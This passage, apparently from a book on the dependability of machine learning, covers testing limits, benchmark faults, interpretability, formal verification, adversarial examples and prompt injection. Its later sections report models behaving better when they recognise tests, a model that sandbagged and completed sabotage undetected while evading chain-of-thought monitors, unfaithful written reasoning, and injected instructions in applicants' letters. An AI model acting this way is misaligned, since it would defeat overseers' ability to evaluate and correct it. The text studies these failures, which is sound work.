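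An observer would need grounds for starting with a more favourable opinion, such as a company's record. If a development method has produced an ultra-reliable product in all of *n* earlier projects, a similar calculation gives it a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of doing so again. After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the new product falls short. Littlewood and Strigini thought combining such a record with a long test without failures would help, but not dramatically.

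Neither paper shows that ultra-reliable software can't exist. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. People knew this because they had run many copies for a long time, but an aviation engineer has to decide whether software is reliable enough before it carries any passengers.

Both papers are about ordinary software, so we can't blame this limit on neural networks or on the haste of the people who build them. With a conventional program, though, engineers can supplement testing by keeping the design simple, making small changes to a version they already trust, and sometimes proving properties mathematically. Entanglement makes it hard to keep a change to a learned system small, and proof does not yet extend to large networks, so engineers have to rely more on testing for these systems.

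Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the oracle and the test equipment are completely trustworthy. Three billion clean results are still good evidence if the oracle overlooks one failure in a hundred, but they are no evidence about a particular kind of failure if it overlooks every failure of that kind.

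Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. Some practitioners they respected refused to assign failure probabilities to design faults, calling the practice a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others had cited arguments like theirs to defend certifying aircraft software without such a figure. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They seem right, because a regulator who approves a system is relying on a low failure rate even if nobody writes the rate down.

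### From 97 per cent to one in a billion

The National Academies committee compared a leading network's 97.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, an error rate of 3.0 per cent, with the error rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> that is a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concluded that existing machine-learning methods could not reach that baseline on their own.

The comparison is rough. The 97.0 per cent figure comes from a 2019 paper by Tan and Le, and it counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. The network's first guess was right about 84 per cent of the time. Aviation engineers state their figure per hour, whereas the network's is per image, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second gives a network 36,000 chances an hour to be wrong. Many ImageNet mistakes, though, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would do no harm on a road. Even so,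 the two failure rates differ by a factor of 30 million, and none of these adjustments comes close to removing that difference.

The committee says safety engineers should design systems that meet the target even though their learned components don't. They might add radar and lidar, which sense objects with radio waves and laser light, in case the camera's network fails. They might also add mechanisms that detect faults, or have the network output an estimate of its uncertainty so that the car can slow down. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports that committee member Thomas Dietterich called for designs that detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup.

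The benefit of redundancy depends on whether components fail independently. If six components each miss an obstacle 3 per cent of the time, independently, all six will miss it together with probability 0.03<sup>6</sup>, or about seven in ten billion, which would meet the target. But if fog blinds all six in one scene out of 10,000, the system fails at least that often, and adding more components that can't see through fog makes no difference.

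The system's reliability therefore depends on whether its components fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered three programs that vote on each output, each running once a second and failing once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the probability that the system fails in an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as about one in a hundred. Testing can't settle whether the failures are independent. If two versions of a program fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably show no joint failure.

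In the best-known experiment on this, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. They add that several versions still did better than one, though by much less than they would have if failures were independent.

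Neural networks also tend to fail on the same cases. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image-recognition networks were each wrong on about 24 per cent of ordinary test images, and a typical pair gave different answers on 16 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have disagreed on at least about 37 per cent of images, because exactly one would have been wrong that often. The 16 per cent disagreement rate means that when one network was wrong, the other was wrong too at least two-thirds of the time. These networks had the same design and training data, so this is close to a worst case for shared errors. A radar and a camera should have much less in common.

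Whole fleets can also fail at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. Carchidi (2026) notes in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* that the sudden, widespread failures appear to have overwhelmed the remote human operators who served as backup. The number of cars that need help on an ordinary day would have been a poor guide to how many operators Waymo needed.

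Fault detection has a similar weakness. The National Academies committee acknowledges that the detector that decides whether a car is still in the conditions its designers intended may itself rely on machine learning, and will make mistakes. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so a detector for unfamiliar objects may miss those that differ from familiar ones in other ways. Engineers test these detectors on unfamiliar objects they have already collected. This assumes that future unfamiliar objects will resemble the collected ones, which the committee says nobody can check before deployment. Redundancy and fault detection probably make systems much safer, but engineers can't show by testing beforehand that they make them safe enough.

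### Tests that do not match use

Even the modest claims based on 3/*n* depend on the test cases matching the conditions of use. If they don't match, running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

Distribution shift is the most common reason a network performs worse in use than in testing. The training data may have gaps, or may come from a simulation that differs from the real world. The mix of cases may also change, as when a hospital adopts a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital with very different patients. Suppose a network is wrong on 1 per cent of common cases and 20 per cent of rare ones. If the share of rare cases rises from 2 to 40 per cent, the overall error rate rises from 1.4 to 8.6 per cent, although the network hasn't changed.

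Shortcut learning is harder to detect. A network learns a shortcut when it relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer, such as snow in pictures of bears or surgeons' ink in pictures of skin cancer. Test pictures from the same source as the training pictures contain the same coincidence, so three thousand tests without an error would only make the testers more confident in a false conclusion about what the network had learned.

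Leakage breaks the separation between training and testing. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, collects reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. A researcher can cause leakage just by using the whole dataset, including the test cases, to fill in missing values. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. A careful researcher can avoid this kind of mistake, so it supports the view that haste is to blame.

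Keeping test cases out of the training data is harder for a developer that trains on much of the internet. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified, including fixes that human programmers had written. Gemini could do this for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter name that wasn't in the problem, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and correctly placed it in a later release of the software. Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions to a related test, SWE-Bench Pro, from the projects'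 records of past changes.

The bound applies to how often the system fails on random inputs, but an attacker can look for one input that makes it fail and use that, without changing the system or the test data. The National Academies committee reported that researchers had not got accuracy much above 70 per cent on RobustBench, which tests image networks against deliberately altered pictures. Random tests are also very unlikely to contain the trigger that activates a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour somebody planted in training.

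### Errors in the tests themselves

Test sets for AI models often contain wrong answers. SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and tests taken from the project serve as the oracle that determines whether the change is correct. In 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three experienced software engineers and kept 500 that seemed sound.

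For its audit of February 2026, OpenAI went back to 138 of the 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the descriptions of 59.4 per cent of these problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution need not have | 35.5% |
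| Tests check for things the description never asked for | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the description didn't give that name, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another, the original programmers had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

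The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, and faulty tests can cause that trouble. It represents about 82 problems with faulty tests, or 16 per cent of the 500. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore score only about 84 per cent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Near that ceiling, a model may score higher because it programs better or because it remembers more of the answers.

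OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited that test in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

A test can contain many errors even in mathematics, where definite answers should make checking easier. FrontierMath, run by the research institute Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a computer checks each submitted answer. In May 2026 Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the correction that followed on 12 June. Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of the problems, and it corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

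These errors can push scores in either direction. A wrong answer key lowers the score of a model that gets the mathematics right, while a leaked answer raises the score of one that can't do it. The two can partly cancel out, so a plausible total doesn't show that the test is sound. Repairing the tests takes patience more than new theory, and the FrontierMath review suggests that AI can help find errors that expert vetting missed. But the experts who wrote the problems were careful and still got many answer keys wrong, even though the questions had definite answers. We should expect at least as much trouble where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

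### When a model recognises a test

Language models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, perhaps because the situation looks contrived or resembles tests in its training data. If the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the test results will be too favourable.

This also weakens the 3/*n* bound. Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests, which would normally put its rate of bad behaviour below 0.1 per cent. If it recognised 90 per cent of the tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the bound rises to 1 per cent. If it recognised all of them, the tests provide no bound. The testers can't correct the bound unless they know which tests the model recognised.

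Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one transcript of each kind, it would give the test the higher rating 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. People did better, at 0.92. Both found it easier to spot tests in which the model was acting as an agent. Because the models were asked to look for tests, the study doesn't show how often they would recognise one unprompted, or whether they would act differently if they did.

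*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, offers evidence that models do act differently when they suspect a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In tests, the rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. The more capable models released since both studies are probably better at telling a test from real use.

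## Looking inside the model: interpretability and formal proof

A team with white-box access can test a model and also record every number it calculates on the way to an answer. The team might hope to find faults in those numbers that its tests missed. The loan reviewer had this access and still couldn't explain a refusal, partly because the model had so many weights and partly because networks tend not to store each piece of information in its own part.

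### Two neurons, three features

The obvious way to interpret a network, finding what each neuron (or unit) responds to, is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and people's names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features, or properties of the input, than it has neurons. It represents each feature as a different pattern across several neurons.

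Suppose that two neurons in a lender's network, A and B, have to keep track of three rare facts about an applicant. Unlike the units in the earlier loan network, these two can take negative values. Training might arrive at this code:

| Fact about the applicant | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Past bankruptcy | 1 | 0 |
| Seasonal work | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recent arrival from abroad | −0.5 | −0.87 |

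Neuron A responds to all three facts and neuron B to two of them, so neither has a single meaning. The next layer can still recover the facts by calculating three scores and replacing any negative score with zero:

- bankruptcy = A
- seasonal work = −0.5A + 0.87B
- recent arrival = −0.5A − 0.87B

For an applicant whose only unusual feature is seasonal work, the scores are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which correctly become 0, 1 and 0. If the applicant has also been bankrupt, the two patterns add up to A = 0.5 and B = 0.87, and the network registers both facts at half strength. If all three facts apply, the patterns cancel, and the applicant looks the same as someone with none of them.

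If each fact applies to one applicant in a hundred, independently of the others, the lender's 10,000 held-out loans would include only about three applicants to whom more than one fact applies. The network makes its mistakes on such applicants, so it gains a third feature with almost no loss of average accuracy, which is all that training measures.

Elhage and colleagues developed this account in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small artificial networks. It fits the many neurons with mixed meanings found in real networks, but Elhage and colleagues were much less sure that the exact geometry of their small models would carry over. Three patterns that share two neurons interfere heavily. Thousands of neurons can hold far more patterns than there are neurons, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes these patterns as directions almost at right angles to one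 another, which keeps the interference small. Someone who examines the model can read the value of every neuron, but has to discover the directions and doesn't know how many there are.

### Linear probes

Researchers use a linear probe to look for the direction of one concept they have chosen. To find out whether the network registers seasonal work, the lender's engineers could run 1,000 applications through it, half of them from seasonal workers, and record the activations (the neurons' values) in one layer. They would then fit a formula, *w*·*h* + *b*, that is positive for the seasonal workers' activations *h* and negative for everyone else's. In the two-neuron example, *w* = (−0.5, 0.87) and *b* = −0.5 would work whenever no more than one of the facts applied. The formula takes little computation, so the engineers can use it to check every new application for that concept.

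The engineers need labelled examples, so somebody must already suspect that the concept matters. Even a successful probe may recover information that the model encodes but does not use, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An applicant's sex, for instance, might be recoverable from activations that record income and occupation, even if it had no separate effect on the decision. To find out whether it had an effect, the engineers would have to alter the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the decisions changed.

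### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find all the directions at once, without labels. It takes in a very large number of recorded activations and learns a dictionary of directions *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on, usually many more than there are neurons. For each activation *h* it calculates how strongly each feature is present, *f*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 0, and rebuilds the activation as *ĥ* = *b* + Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*d*<sub>*i*</sub>. In the standard version, training minimises

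‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. A successful autoencoder applied to the two neurons above would return the three rows of the table. A person or another model then labels each feature based on the inputs that activate it most.

In 2024, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, cited recent work that had found sparse autoencoders effective for discovering features people could interpret. Much the same team at Google DeepMind then tried the method on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those the detector was trained on. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse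 on this task than simple linear probes.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, countered that even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not produce a better classifier than a probe, so the experiment was weak evidence of the dictionary's quality. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a large performance gap still suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. The team member had also lost confidence in the autoencoders for other reasons, including failures on several other tasks and features missing from the dictionaries.

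Marks considers interpretability most valuable when engineers lack data that would isolate the problem. His example was a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies and relied partly on gender. Researchers removed the gender-related features without needing examples labelled by gender. But he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which made the success less impressive.

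The same thing happened in a wider comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) observes that earlier reports of success each examined a single example in detail, against baselines of varying rigour. When its researchers used autoencoders to look for misleading correlations and poor-quality data, the results seemed promising until they found that simpler methods did about as well. They did not rule out that autoencoders might be useful for other tasks.

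Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so these comparisons can't show how many a dictionary has missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. Real activations may have a different structure, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. But it suggests that failing to find a dangerous feature in a dictionary is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

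### Circuit tracing

Probes and autoencoders identify what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from there to an answer. Circuit tracing tries to reconstruct those steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic.

The researchers first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features stood in for many of the original model's neurons. To trace an answer, they take one prompt and the word the model produced next, and calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to that word. They discard the weak links and group related features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that may have led to the answer.

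When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a direct link from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because the graph had predicted the effect of changing the model.

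Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. One reason is that the replacement model copies the original imperfectly, and the researchers fill the gaps with error terms they can't interpret. The graphs also don't explain how the model's attention layers move information between words, specifically what determines which words these layers draw on. When the model has to choose which of three listed years World War II ended in, the graph traces its answer to option B being marked as correct, but omits how the model worked that out.

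Anthropic's researchers had the weights, could run any experiment they liked on the model, and worked slowly and carefully, yet they succeeded with only a quarter of the prompts. Secrecy doesn't explain this result and haste probably doesn't either, which supports JASON's suggestion that the difficulty lies in the networks, though the field is young and the tools may improve. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have jointly replicated and extended the method.

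A graph also covers only one prompt. The loan reviewer could read two lines of code and work out everyone a fault had affected, but an engineer with a graph of one bad answer would still have to find out which other prompts the model processes in the same way.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a cheaper way to read activations in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens starts from a calculation of how a small change to the activations *h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> in layer *ℓ* would alter the activations in the final layer, at the same word or any later one. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

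*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>/∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>.

Multiplying an activation by *J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> gives an estimate of its usual effect on the final layer. The model's last step then converts that estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The method needs no labels or dictionary.

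When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose a sport and then name it, "soccer" ranked high on the list just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part that the lens could express, typically 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. A small share of the model's activity evidently controls most of what it can report.

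This could help when a model recognises that it is being tested. During safety tests, the lens sometimes detected words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed those directions, the model could behave maliciously in ways it had not before. Testers might use such readings to estimate how many tests the model had recognised, then correct the 3/*n* bound. Auditors can also use the readings to look for deliberately planted behaviour.

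The absence of worrying words from a list is weaker evidence than their presence. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and it doesn't show how they relate to one another. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. The part of the activations that the lens can express never accounts for more than 10 per cent of their variance, and much of the model's routine processing happens outside that part. A model could probably rely on a shortcut, such as snow in pictures of bears, without "snow" appearing in any list.

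### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone with access to this text can read it without special tools. It is also part of the computation, because each step becomes input for the next. On a long problem, a mistake or a forbidden plan will therefore often appear in the text.

But the text may omit or misdescribe the computation that produced an answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92, while another determined that it must end in 5 because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to produce explanations by imitating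 those in its training data, and had learned to add by a separate process. In another case, the researchers gave the model a target answer. It worked backwards and invented an intermediate result that would lead there, but a reader who checked only the written steps would have mistaken this for a calculation.

OpenAI uses chains of thought to monitor its models. Gizmodo reports that several of its researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and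 it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a less monitorable model would also have received fewer of them. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

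Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can pass information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Several outside safety experts worried more that OpenAI's example would normalize the technique and that competitors would extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

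### Proving that a network has a property

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a network has a stated property for every input in some set, including those nobody has tested. It doesn't require anyone to understand the network. For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. Given an image *x* with the correct label *c*, the verifier tries to prove that the network assigns *c* to every image that differs from *x* by at most *ε* in each pixel. A lender might instead ask for proof that predicted risk never falls when debts rise. Testers could check this on 1,000 applications, but a proof would cover all 10<sup>40</sup> possible applications.

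The loan network's units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative sums into zero. For any given pattern of units that are on (output above zero) and off (output zero), the network's calculation up to its final sum is a linear formula, which a verifier can check easily. But 200 hidden units have 2<sup>200</sup> possible on-off patterns, or about 10<sup>60</sup>.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that stays fast on the hardest cases, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of many clauses such as "*a* or *b* or *c*" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can calculate

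1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*),

which is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. For "not *a*" it uses 1 − *a*. Adding up these results gives the number of satisfied clauses, and a few extra units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the total never reaches the number of clauses is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast puzzle-solver.

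The result concerns the worst case, and verifiers can often avoid checking most of the on-off patterns by calculating bounds. Suppose a small network calculates *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1) for *x* between 0 and 2, and the engineers want to prove that *y* is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, but these bounds show only that *y* lies between −1 and 2. The verifier therefore splits the problem at *x* = 1. Below that point *y* equals *x*, and above it *y* equals 1, so *y* is never negative. Practical tools combine tighter bounds with as few splits as possible, but the number of splits can still become unmanageable.

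Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved several properties about which manoeuvres the networks would advise, and found a counterexample to another. Tools have improved much since then. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition still includes those networks, along with larger image classifiers and small vision transformers. One past task used an image network with about 138 million weights. The tools prove limited properties of these networks within a time limit. The leading language models are far larger, and nobody has a comparable proof of anything useful about their behaviour as a whole.

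The other difficulty is deciding what to prove, which faster computers wouldn't solve. To prove that a car's vision network recognises pedestrians, engineers would need a mathematical definition of every image that contains one. They trained a network because they had no such definition. A proof of local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a single labelled image, so it doesn't cover the same pedestrian in fog or from another angle, because those images differ from the original by far more than *ε*. A network may also be robust around an image it misclassifies. If it mistakes a dog in the snow for a bear, the proof would only guarantee that it makes the same mistake when a few pixels change.

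Proof is still very useful for the parts of a specification that people can write down, such as the lender's rule about debts or limits on what a controller may command. JASON's proposal to surround a network with components that can be verified by ordinary methods depends on properties of this kind.

### Whether dependable systems need to be transparent

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks engineers should not build opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. She also denies that opaque models are usually more accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised fields, as in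 lending.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin's group produced a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and number of past offences, that was about as accurate on data from a county in Florida. A defendant could check those rules by hand and notice a clerk's mistake. COMPAS is secret, but it may not be opaque in the way the loan network is. The example therefore shows that simple models can compete more clearly than it shows that COMPAS was impossible to understand.

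Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends opaque tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. They relied on evidence that the treatments worked. Medicine has also adopted harmful treatments because the theory behind them sounded convincing. London concludes that regulators should demand careful testing of a system's accuracy and reliability at a particular task, and restrict it to that task. Requiring explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate tool.

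A medical case shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A rule-based model learned from hospital records that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Neural networks trained on the same data were more accurate, but the team decided not to use them because they might have learned the same pattern, or a similar one that nobody would notice.

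Testing the model on held-out patients from the same records would not have exposed the mistake, but people who could read the rules saw it at once. London could fairly answer that held-out data was the wrong test. A drug trial measures what happens to patients when doctors give them the drug, so the equivalent here would be a trial in which doctors acted on the model's predictions. Such a trial might have revealed the danger, but only by exposing patients to it.

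Rudin's argument is stronger for the lender, who can probably find a readable formula that predicts defaults about as well as the network. Her advice is harder to follow for language and many kinds of image, where nobody has built a readable model that performs as well as the opaque ones. That leaves only London's standard, which is more demanding than it looks. Aspirin is the same drug in every tablet, but retraining a model or accepting a vendor's update produces something that nobody has tried. Medicine also tolerates failures that aviation would not. A trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one person in 10,000, and doctors may learn of it only after the drug is on sale.

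## Attacks through the input and why detecting them is hard

An attacker can make a model fail just by choosing its input, without changing its weights or training data. The dishonest broker does this by adjusting a loan application until the network approves it. Unlike poisoning the training data, this leaves no trace in the model, so a defender has to recognise the attack from the input.

### How tiny changes add up

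The panda picture that JASON reproduced comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified the original photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. The researchers changed the colour values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong.

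A simple calculation shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose a classifier takes a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels, which is 120,000 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "gibbon". An attacker who may change each number by at most *ε* does best to raise it by *ε* where the weight is positive and lower it by *ε* where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the total upwards, and altogether it rises by

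*ε* × (average size of a weight) × (number of inputs).

If *ε* is 0.004 and the average weight is 0.01, the total rises by 0.004 × 0.01 × 120,000 = 4.8. A picture with a total of −2, which the usual conversion turns into a 12 per cent probability of a gibbon, now has a total of 2.8, or 94 per cent. If the attacker had raised and lowered the numbers at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 0.014. Random testing is therefore very unlikely to find an adversarial example, even when one differs only slightly from an ordinary picture.

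A deep network is more complicated than one sum, but an attacker can use a method similar to the one that trains it. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed each pixel by *ε* in the direction that increased the loss. A single step was often enough to make the network misclassify the image, which they took as evidence that deep networks behave much like simple sums. That explanation is in dispute, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of an adversarial example than in a random direction. Bad training data can't be the whole cause, since *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one such step also works on untrained networks with random weights.

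Transparent models can be attacked too. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a plain weighted sum trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent, although the changes to the images were large enough to notice. Anyone could read that classifier's weights, as with the simple models Rudin recommends. The number of inputs matters more than opacity. The lender's simple formula has only twenty, so an attacker would have to falsify some of them substantially.

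Attackers often don't need a network's weights, because an adversarial example made for one network tends to fool others that do the same job. Training on adversarial examples helps. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it, the error rate under one kind of attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) notes that a small rotation or rescaling of an invisibly altered picture usually restores the network's original answer, so such a picture would probably not fool a self-driving car that photographed it from the road. Attackers outside the laboratory are more likely to succeed with patterns that people can see.

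### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker can exploit a language model in plain English. Suppose the lender uses one to summarise the letters that applicants attach to their forms. The software joins the lender's instructions and the letter into a single prompt. If the letter also contains an instruction, such as to describe the applicant as a safe borrower, the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection. Current language models do not enforce a boundary between the developer's instructions and untrusted text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that developers treat the reply as if the model kept the two apart.

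Database programmers once had a similar-looking problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a name, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending the database the command first, with a marked space for the name, so that the database would not treat anything in that space as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data. English has no such grammar, and developers train language models to follow instructions wherever they appear. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C warned that there may never be a complete fix and that defenders should focus on limiting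 the damage.

A loan officer who read the letter would probably notice the odd sentence, but the lender installed the system so that nobody would have to read every letter. Honest letters also contain instructions, such as "Please call my employer to confirm my salary," so a filter can't simply remove them all. It has to determine whom a sentence addresses and whether the writer has the right to ask, and nobody has a precise specification for that.

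### Detecting attacks instead of resisting them

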